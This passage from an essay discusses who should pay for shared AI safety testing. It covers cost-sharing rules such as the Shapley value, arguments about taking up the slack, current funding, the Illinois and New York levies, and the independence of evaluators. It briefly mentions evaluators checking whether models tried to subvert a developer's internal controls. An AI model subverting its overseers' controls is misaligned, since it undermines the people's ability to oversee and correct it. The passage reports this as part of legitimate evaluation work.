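There is a quicker way to get these numbers. All three developers need the first $30 million of testing, so each pays $10 million. Only A and B need the next $30 million, so they pay $15 million each. Only A needs the last $60 million. C therefore pays $10 million, B pays 10 + 15 = $25 million, and A pays 10 + 15 + 60 = $85 million.

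Economists call this an airport problem, because large planes need longer runways than small ones. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that a simple rule others had proposed for landing charges gives the Shapley value. Dubey listed some natural properties of a good division of runway costs in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* (1982) and proved that only the Shapley value has them all. Thomson (2014) notes in *Cost allocation and airport problems* that people often think of dividing the cost layer by layer when they first hear the problem. Farmers also commonly share the cost of irrigation ditches this way, since a farm near the source uses less of the ditch than one at the far end.

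### What each division makes equal

All these divisions treat the developers equally in some respect. The last two rows of the table, taken from Thomson's survey, show further attempts at equality.

| Division | A pays ($ million) | B pays | C pays | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | Payments |
| By revenue | 72 | 36 | 12 | Share of revenue paid |
| By benefit | 60 | 48 | 12 | Benefit per dollar |
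| By layer (Shapley value) | 85 | 25 | 10 | Payments for each layer among those who need it |
| Equal split without subsidies | 60 | 30 | 30 | Payments, as far as possible without subsidising A |
| Equal savings | 90 | 30 | 0 | Savings compared with paying alone |

The equal split is the hardest to defend. It takes 0.4% of C's revenue and only about 0.07% of A's. C gets a tenth of the benefits, so it gains overall only if the testing is worth more than $400 million a year to the three developers together. Each developer's share also depends on how many companies there are. If B and C merged, they would pay $60 million together instead of $80 million, and A's bill would rise from $40 million to $60 million, although the models and the tests would be the same.

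Thomson requires that no group pay more than it would cost to meet that group's own needs. The equal split fails this test because C pays $40 million when its own testing costs $30 million. B and C together pay $80 million when $60 million would cover them both, so they are helping to pay for advanced tests that only A needs. C may not be able to set up its own testing body, but Thomson thinks the cost of doing so is still a meaningful standard. The test allows the rich to help the poor, since a split in which A paid the whole $120 million would pass.

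Under the revenue division, each developer pays 0.12% of its revenue. This works well for something like an incident database, where it is hard to say who needs which part. But revenue is only a rough guide to what a company can afford. Developer A might earn $60 billion and spend $70 billion on staff and data centres, or it might make most of its money selling phones. The revenue division also charges a careful large developer more than a reckless small one.

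The benefit division follows Simmons's suggestion that burdens should be proportional to benefits. If the testing is worth $240 million in total, each developer gets $2 in benefits for every $1 it pays. But each developer knows its own benefit best and can save money by understating it. If B persuades the others that it benefits half as much as it really does, the ratio of A's, B's and C's payments becomes 5 to 2 to 1. B's bill falls from $48 million to $30 million, while A's rises to $75 million and C's to $15 million. A developer that doesn't care whom its models hurt may also see little benefit in testing, and it would be perverse to charge it less for that reason.

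The layer division seems best for a testing body, provided that more dangerous models need more expensive tests. Developers then pay for the risk they create as well as for the service they use. This division can be hard on a small company. If A and C swapped models, C would have the one that needs $120 million of testing and would pay $85 million, or 0.85% of its revenue. But C doesn't have to release such a model.

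The division also gives developers a reason to deny that they need the expensive tests. Thomson points out that research on airport problems has mostly treated needs as fixed, although what people ask for may depend on what they have to pay. An airline can't land a large plane on a short runway, but a developer can release a model that nobody has tested properly. So someone other than the developer should decide which tests a model needs.

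The other attempts at equality show how much the choice matters. Splitting the cost as equally as possible without making B and C subsidise A means charging B and C $30 million each. C then pays as much as its own testing would cost, and B and C together pay the $60 million that would cover them both. A pays the remaining $60 million. Another option is to equalise savings. The developers would pay 120 + 60 + 30 = $210 million if each bought its own testing, but together they pay $120 million. Dividing the $90 million saving equally gives each developer $30 million, so C would pay nothing, which seems too generous to a company that earns $10 billion a year and needs the tests.

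The parties can also combine need with ability to pay. Thomson describes a version of the layer division in which some parties count for more than others. If the developers divide each layer by revenue, A pays $18 million towards the first layer, B $9 million and C $3 million. A and B then pay $20 million and $10 million towards the second, and A pays for the third. The totals are $98 million for A, $19 million for B and $3 million for C. This would make sense if C were struggling, but isn't necessary if C can easily afford $10 million.

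Sometimes equal wellbeing matters more than equal payments, especially when the members serve people who depend on them. Maniquet and Sprumont (2004), in *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good*, measure someone's wellbeing by the amount of the good that, if free, would satisfy them as much as what they now get and pay. Suppose a hospital and a clinic pay for access to the same library of medical AI tests. The hospital would be just as satisfied with half the library for free, and the clinic with a quarter. By this measure the clinic is worse off, so there is a case for reducing its fee. The measure is less useful for A, B and C, because there is no obvious reason to care whether three companies are equally satisfied.

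### Ten cents from every user

The developers might prefer to charge the public. If 1.2 billion people use their products, charging each of them 10 cents would raise the full $120 million. This could be unfair even though hardly anyone would notice.

But a shop that secretly adds a cent to every bill cheats its customers, even if none of them would miss the money. The 10-cent charge would similarly save A, B and C $120 million that they have good reasons to pay. Unlike a person who asks a chatbot for two recipes a year, the developers create most of the risk and make money from it.

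A flat charge also treats very different users alike. Someone who earns $2 a day would pay as much as a millionaire, and someone who uses AI once a year would pay as much as someone who runs a business with it. If an organisation counted as one user, a bank with 50,000 employees would pay 10 cents. If forty other bodies introduced the same charge, each user would pay $4.10 a year, which is a lot for some people to pay for services they rarely use.

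Collecting such small amounts would also be wasteful. If each payment costs 30 cents to process, the charge has to be 40 cents to raise 10 cents, and users pay $480 million for a body that costs $120 million. Collecting the money from three developers would be much cheaper, even if they pass some of it on in their prices. If they do, and they charge by use, heavy users would probably pay more than occasional ones.

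### What people accept when shares are unequal

Each developer can find a fair-sounding rule that suits it. Of the first four divisions in the table, A pays least under the equal split, while B and C pay least under the layer division. Experiments suggest that people also favour rules that help them, although they don't ignore fairness.

In *Sharing the Fruit of Labor*, Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) had pairs of anonymous participants produce a common "pie" and then divide it in an ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, usually neither gets anything. Proposers who had produced less than half the pie offered an equal split. Those who had produced more than half made offers between an equal split and one proportional to each person's contribution. For example, someone who made 70% of a $10 pie would offer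 the other person between $3 and $5. Responders generally accepted both equal and proportional offers, and rejected only those that were unfair by both standards.

*Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five experiments, with 900 participants in total, in which people chose between two public goods. In the first experiment, people contributed more to the good with the higher total return and to the one that benefited everyone equally. In later experiments, the good with the higher return also benefited people unequally. Those who gained most from the inequality contributed more to that good, while those who gained least mostly ignored the higher return and favoured the equal good.

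In the last of these experiments, people with no stake in the result expected participants to follow the same self-serving pattern, but thought everyone ought to contribute more to the equal good, whatever their position. This is some reason to let outsiders help choose how AI companies divide a bill. A, B and C are likely to favour different rules even if all are sincere.

None of these experiments tested firms, and Bediou and colleagues studied how people divide gains, which may differ from how they divide costs. The experiments are also evidence of what people accept, which isn't always just. A small developer might accept the equal split because A is its largest customer, but that wouldn't make the split fair. Still, the finding that people tolerate more than one standard suggests that a testing body could get its members to accept any of several reasonable divisions without waiting for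 them to agree on the best one.

### If B refuses to pay

Suppose A, B and C have agreed on the equal split despite its faults, and B then refuses to pay its $40 million. A and C could keep the body running by each paying $60 million instead of $40 million. Philosophers call this "taking up the slack", and they disagree about whether people can have a duty to do it.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that A and C don't have to cover what B fails to pay, at least when the duty is to benefit others. He thinks such duties belong to everyone collectively, so each person has to do only what they would have to do if everybody did their part. On this view, A and C owe $40 million each whatever B does. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, raises the same problem about countries that agree to limit their fishing or emissions and then see others break the agreement.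 Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, explain why Miller sides with Murphy. If a fallen tree stops someone from helping, nobody is to blame, but a person who refuses to help is responsible for the failure, and Miller thinks it would be wrong to shift the burden onto those who complied.

*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) answers Murphy's complaint by applying it to the people who need protection. If A and C shouldn't suffer because of B's failings, neither should those people, who have much more to lose. An extra $20 million is about 0.03% of A's revenue, whereas a patient could die in an attack that the missing tests would have prevented.

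Kugelberg and Stemplowska test Murphy's view with a case in which ten adults stand around a pond where ten children are drowning. Each adult should save one child. If one adult quickly saves all ten, the other nine no longer have to save anyone, so each adult's duty depends on what the others do. Similarly, if a philanthropist paid the testing body's whole bill, A and C would no longer owe it $40 million each. If other people's actions can reduce a duty, it is hard to see why they can never increase it.

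It is also unclear when to fix the shares. The adults may arrive at the pond one by one, and developers often enter and leave the AI industry. If B had gone bankrupt the day before the agreement, A and C would have agreed to pay $60 million each. It seems arbitrary that they each owe $20 million less because B dropped out a day later.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that neither Murphy nor Miller would let the children drown. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, and Miller thinks the remaining adults have a humanitarian duty to help, though not a duty of justice. But Murphy does apply his principle to recurring emergencies, and a testing body needs money every year.

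Climate philosophers have defended taking up the slack in a case more like this one. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) argue that countries that do their part have a reason to make up for those that don't, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. *A Changing Moral Climate* argues that capable states should cut their emissions by more than they would have to if every state complied. If AI poses a comparable danger, A has a similar reason to pay more than $40 million.

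Covering B's share would be unfair to A, but this doesn't settle whether A should do it. Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that the unfairness comes from the person who refuses to help, not from the principle that others should help more. On his account, B wrongs both the people it fails to protect and the developers that have to cover for it. This is the most convincing position in the debate, because A can complain about B without leaving the public to bear the consequences of B's refusal.

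Finley also considers a case where both B and C refuse, and A is willing to pay at most $60 million. B might say its refusal hasn't cost A anything, because if B had helped, A and B would still have had to pay $60 million each. C can say the same, and if both are right, nobody is to blame for A's extra $20 million. Finley compares them to voters. One vote rarely decides an election, but everyone who votes for the winner helps to elect them. Likewise, B and C both help to create A's extra burden, even though neither could have removed it alone.

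But if A always covers for B, B has less reason to pay next year. Finley discusses this worry, which the philosopher L. J. Cohen raised about people who leave charity to those with "tenderer consciences". Finley answers that B can predict that A will pay without having any right to expect it, so B still does wrong. This is correct, but it may not persuade B to pay. A could reduce the temptation by covering the gap one year at a time and publicly treating the money as a debt.

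Murphy's view protects A less than it might seem to, because it covers duties to help and not duties to avoid harming people. About duties to avoid harm, Murphy writes that "we are not in it together, but each on our own." Suppose the body has only $80 million and stops running its most advanced tests, which A's models need. A can't justify releasing an untested model by saying that it paid its fair share. It has to pay for the missing tests or hold the model back, even though B caused the shortage.

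There is much less reason to ask C for more. C's $40 million is already above the $30 million that its own testing would cost, and $60 million would be 0.6% of its revenue. If A covers the whole gap, it pays $80 million, or about 0.13% of its revenue, the same percentage B would have paid. B would then owe A $40 million. A could cancel this debt, but it could not release B from its duty to let evaluators examine its models.

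## How the infrastructure is paid for and whether payment may be compelled

If developer B refuses to pay its $40 million, A can complain but can't collect the money, though a legislature could. Whether it should depends partly on how well the infrastructure works without forcing developers to pay. Laws in Illinois and New York will start charging large AI developers for oversight in January 2027. Until then, the main shared bodies rely on taxpayers, charities and companies that choose to give.

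### Who pays now

Developers have contributed jointly to the AI Safety Fund since October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists as supporters. By December 2025, 11 new grantees had received more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum gives one total for companies and philanthropists together, so the developers' share could be well below $10 million.

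In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and the institute later announced another £12 million. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that about £5.6 million of the total was a pledge from OpenAI. The institute has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, but funders often pay research grants in instalments, so some of this money may still be unpaid.

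American taxpayers fund CAISI. In a letter asking for more money, House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording Congress agreed on, which makes the $55 million a minimum but allows only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million.

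Charities pay for much of the independent evaluation. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced that METR expected about $17 million from a group of donors. METR's other supporters include foundations, individuals and UK AISI. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and publishes benchmarks. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant, dated October 2026, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

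| Recipient | Amount | Date | Main source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Developers and philanthropists | Total size of the fund |
| AI Safety Fund's newest grantees | Over $5 million | By December 2025 | The fund | Paid |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round | Governments, companies and charities | Awarded |
| CAISI | $11.0 million | Fiscal year 2026 | US taxpayers | Budget |
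| CAISI | $28.0 million | Fiscal year 2027 | US taxpayers | Requested |
| METR | About $17 million | October 2024 | Philanthropists | Committed |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Listed as a grant |

The amounts cover different periods, and adding them would count some money twice because the newest grantees' $5 million came from the AI Safety Fund's total. Still, a single donor can contribute more than an industry's joint fund. Coefficient Giving's one grant to Epoch AI is about twice the total the Forum reports for the AI Safety Fund.

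### What developers promised in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

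None of these promises settled who would pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic now pays the consulting firm Accenture directly as its first embedded evaluator, but has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is far more than any amount in the table, but it is a forecast, and a company can spend such money on its own products without contributing to the shared infrastructure.

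The evaluators' freedom to publish was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both developers were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the usual removal of confidential information, not approval rights over full reports.

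On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they can use most internal tools but can't see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

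OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

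This access is a contribution that money can't replace. But METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so its donors pay for its staff to inspect some of the richest companies in the industry. If developers owe most of the cost because they create the risk, the donors are paying what the developers owe.

### What Illinois, New York and the EU charge for

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. A developer is covered if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

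The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, and publish the auditor's report with permitted redactions. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Most of this money therefore pays for checking one company, and it adds to the shared infrastructure only if others can learn from the published report.

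Illinois also charges a fee that helps fund something more widely useful, a system through which developers and the public can report serious incidents. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must pay its "pro rata share" of what the state spends on administering the law, which includes running this system. From 2029 the state must publish yearly summaries, but the individual reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the system is much more closed than the AI Incident Database.

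New York will charge a similar fee under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Large frontier developers must cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, again in pro rata shares. The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law, but doesn't require annual audits. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* confirms that developers must pay these charges and register with the new oversight office.

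Neither statute specifies what the shares should be proportional to. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act. If the state recovered all of this equally from developers A, B and C in the earlier example, each would pay about $3.47 million. If it split the amount by revenue, A would pay $6.24 million, B $3.12 million and C $1.04 million. C would pay more than three times as much under the equal split, though still only about 0.03% of its revenue.

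The fee doesn't have to pay for New York's new centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that $55 million in "donations and capital" backs the centre. So the state compels developers to fund their supervisor but relies at least partly on gifts for the centre, which is the clearer example of shared safety infrastructure.

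The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, shows how a government might define each contributor's share. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the European Commission a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee is proportional to the number of users, but can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year.

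User numbers are a reasonable measure of how many people a platform could affect. They would be less suitable for a frontier developer, since a model with very few users could still help one of them attack a hospital. A fee cap based on profits would be even less suitable. A developer that earns $60 billion and spends $70 billion has no net income and would pay nothing. Meta made a similar complaint about the existing fee, arguing that loss-making companies pay nothing and leave others to pay too much.

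Meta and TikTok challenged their supervision fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees, because the Commission should have established its method for counting users through a different legal procedure. The court kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct this, and it didn't reject charging platforms for supervision. A government that charges AI developers by users, revenue or risk could face a similar challenge unless its legislature makes clear who may choose the formula.

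### The case for compulsion

Cullity's account of free riding is a natural starting point for an argument for compulsion. If a scheme meets his three conditions, a company that benefits without paying claims a privilege that the other companies don't have, so it can't object to a levy merely by saying that it should be free to keep its money. But the conditions have to hold for the compulsory version of the scheme, once the cost of collection and the harm done by penalties are counted. A levy that raised $10 million and cost developers $15 million in paperwork might not meet them, even though a voluntary scheme would.

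Compulsion can also reassure companies that want to pay. In the earlier example of five developers, each comes out $10 million ahead if all contribute to the testing tool. Suppose each is willing to pay only if the others do, but none trusts the others to pay. Then nobody pays, and the tool doesn't get built. A law that makes all five pay would give each what it wanted. They could consistently support the law while refusing to pay without it, just as a fisherman can support a limit on everyone's catch while fishing heavily until it applies.

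The threat of punishment has to be credible. A developer that drops out while the other four pay gains $6 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't stop one that cared only about money. The fines in Illinois may also be too low. A developer that skips an audit faces at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $4 million, skipping it could be cheaper, apart from the damage to the developer's reputation. For an unpaid fee, the law lists a penalty equal to the amount owed. Unless the state collects that penalty on top of the debt, a developer might lose little by waiting to be caught.

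Companies could try to reassure one another without the state. For example, the five developers could sign a contract that binds them only if all five sign. Each would then choose between gaining $10 million and gaining nothing, so all have a reason to sign. This is better than compulsion if it works, because nobody has to pay for a tool they don't want. But one developer could hold out for a discount, and the contract becomes harder to arrange as the number of companies grows.

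The contract also fails when most of the benefit goes to the public. In the earlier variation, each developer pays $10 million and gets only $5 million back, while the public avoids $200 million in injuries. No developer that cares only about profit would sign. Cullity's principle doesn't justify a levy either, since none of the developers would gain overall. The risk the developers create could still justify one. This seems the best argument for compulsion in AI safety, because it doesn't depend on whether the developers benefit from one another's work.

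A levy also solves the problem of applying fair play to infrastructure that doesn't exist yet, such as a testing laboratory nobody has paid for. A legislature can make everyone start contributing at the same time, so no company has to go first and wait to see whether others follow.

Finally, people disagree about which infrastructure is worth having. One developer might want a better incident database, another might want more tests for biological risks, and a third might think both are a waste of money. If each could refuse to fund anything it hadn't chosen, the laboratory might never be built, even if almost everyone agreed that some kind was necessary. A legislature can vote on which kind to build even if people still disagree about which is best. The losers have a reason to accept the result if they could argue their case, the choice was reasonable, and they can try to change it later.

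This argument is limited because companies don't vote, and neither do foreigners who own or work for them. New York's law applies to models that operate in the state even if their developers are based elsewhere. Those developers should at least be able to comment on the formula and challenge it in court, as Meta and TikTok did in the EU. Another limit is that a useless test isn't worth paying for, even if voters approve it.

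### Why a duty may not justify force

Even if a company ought to contribute, the state may have no right to force it to, just as nobody may force a guest to thank the host. Enforcement is expensive, and officials can abuse the power or make mistakes. Anyone who defends compulsion therefore has to show that the good at stake is important enough and that gentler methods are likely to fail.

Some infrastructure can be funded without compulsion. The Frontier Model Forum can exclude companies that don't pay their fees from its channel for sharing warnings, so it doesn't need a levy to stop free riding. A toolkit that mainly saves engineers time could sell support to the companies that use it. Compulsion is harder to replace when a tool protects people who aren't its customers, since they can't be excluded from that protection and may not know the tool exists.

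A more serious objection is that the science of testing is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings where researchers ran the tests. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, thinks they are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A legislature that forced every developer to buy today's tests could waste a lot of money, and people might wrongly assume that a model was safe because it had passed.

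But poor tests are also a reason to fund research into better ones, which individual companies have little incentive to pay for. The objection counts more against a law that specifies tests than against a levy whose managers can change what they fund. It is also weaker against incident reporting, which doesn't require predicting how a model will behave.

Requiring developers to pay can also favour large companies. If every developer has to buy a $3 million audit, a developer with $60 billion in revenue spends 0.005% of it, while one with $600 million spends 0.5%. Large companies might welcome the rule because it puts new competitors at a disadvantage.

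Illinois and New York partly avoid this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the fee, and Illinois also exempts them from the audit. But a developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million goes from paying nothing to paying the full fee, so a gradual rate would be fairer. A small developer can also train a dangerous model. Both states still require it to report serious incidents if its model crosses the computing threshold, but neither requires an audit. It would make more sense to require audits of small developers too and pay for them from the levy on larger developers. If a small developer's model needed unusually expensive tests, the developer could reasonably be charged for those.

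### A levy or general taxation

Governments could avoid most of these disputes by paying for the infrastructure out of general taxation. The $28.0 million requested from Congress for CAISI comes to about eight cents per US resident. The state already has a way to collect the money, and a progressive income tax takes more from the rich than from the poor. Taxation also suits a good that protects everybody, including people who never use AI.

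The disadvantage is that taxpayers then bear costs that developers create. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from a model that makes hospitals easier to attack, and the government spends $20 million on tests and warnings to protect them. If the money comes from general taxes, most of it comes from people who had nothing to do with the model. The developer also has no financial reason to reduce the cost of protecting people from its next model. A levy could give it one only if the amount depended on risk, rather than being flat or based only on revenue.

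Developers may pass a levy on in their prices, but their customers at least use the products that make the infrastructure necessary.

Tax funding can also be unstable. The administration's request for 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting the total budget of NIST, which houses it, from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. A future administration could reverse these priorities. A levy that automatically covers a body's costs is steadier, and the Illinois fee includes any shortfall from earlier years. But automatic funding gives officials less reason to keep costs down, so the legislature should review their spending.

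Developers and general taxation could pay for different things. Developers should pay for testing their own models and for the officials who supervise them, because their work creates these costs. General taxation is a better source for basic research and for warning systems that protect everyone, including against models whose makers nobody can find. The division will be arbitrary in places. An incident database, for instance, could reasonably receive money from both.

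### Whether a paid inspector can stay independent

If developers ought to pay for inspections, they seem to gain power over the inspectors. An evaluator that relies on one developer for half its income has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks. Accenture's relationship with Anthropic goes beyond the fee, because the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. Tom's Guide also mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against major commercial ties between a developer and the people embedded there to assess it.

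METR now refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it once accepted donations from some employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. But METR still uses significant amounts of model access from the companies that would otherwise cost money. A developer that disliked one of its reports could withdraw this access or refuse it in future.

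Independence therefore depends both on who pays and on what a developer can withdraw after an unfavorable report. The table compares four arrangements, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the developer could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees, access and other business |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | METR's donors | Access and free use of models |
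| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | Next year's contract |
| Public inspector funded by a levy | A public body | All covered developers | Nothing directly |

The Illinois law prevents a developer from cutting an auditor's fee because of an unfavorable report, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. If an honest report leads the client to leave, the auditor loses up to $27 million in future fees, which gives it an incentive to write favorable reports. Requiring developers to keep the same auditor for several years, or to change auditors on a fixed schedule, would weaken that incentive.

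Pooling money also helps, because no single company controls it. Apollo Research received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped finance, and is now one of the evaluators assessing OpenAI. This is less worrying than a direct payment, since several companies and philanthropists contributed to the fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, whose board consists of its member companies' representatives, then took over. A pool protects an evaluator much better if the companies it inspects don't run the pool. The Alignment Project also takes money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but a government institute runs it, and the money goes to researchers rather than the institute's own testers.

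A levy could separate payment from control completely. Developers would have to pay regardless of what the inspectors found, and a public body would choose the inspectors. This would meet two demands that currently conflict: that developers pay for the risks they create, and that inspectors not depend on developers. METR could perhaps accept such money without giving up the independence its present rule protects, and its donors could then spend their money on something else.

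Public inspectors would still face political pressure. According to Gates and Szakal, the purposes of CAISI's proposed expansion include "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A government with that goal might not want its inspectors to embarrass an American company. Developers can also lobby officials to reduce a levy or appoint lenient inspectors. A fixed term for the head of the inspecting body and a legal right to publish would help, as would letting nonprofits with private donors run their own tests.

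Illinois could move in this direction without creating a new tax. The state can already charge developers a fee to administer its law, so it could amend the law to assign auditors itself and pay them from that fee. The main practical difficulty would be finding enough qualified auditors, since few organisations know how to inspect a frontier developer and the developers are already competing to hire the same people.
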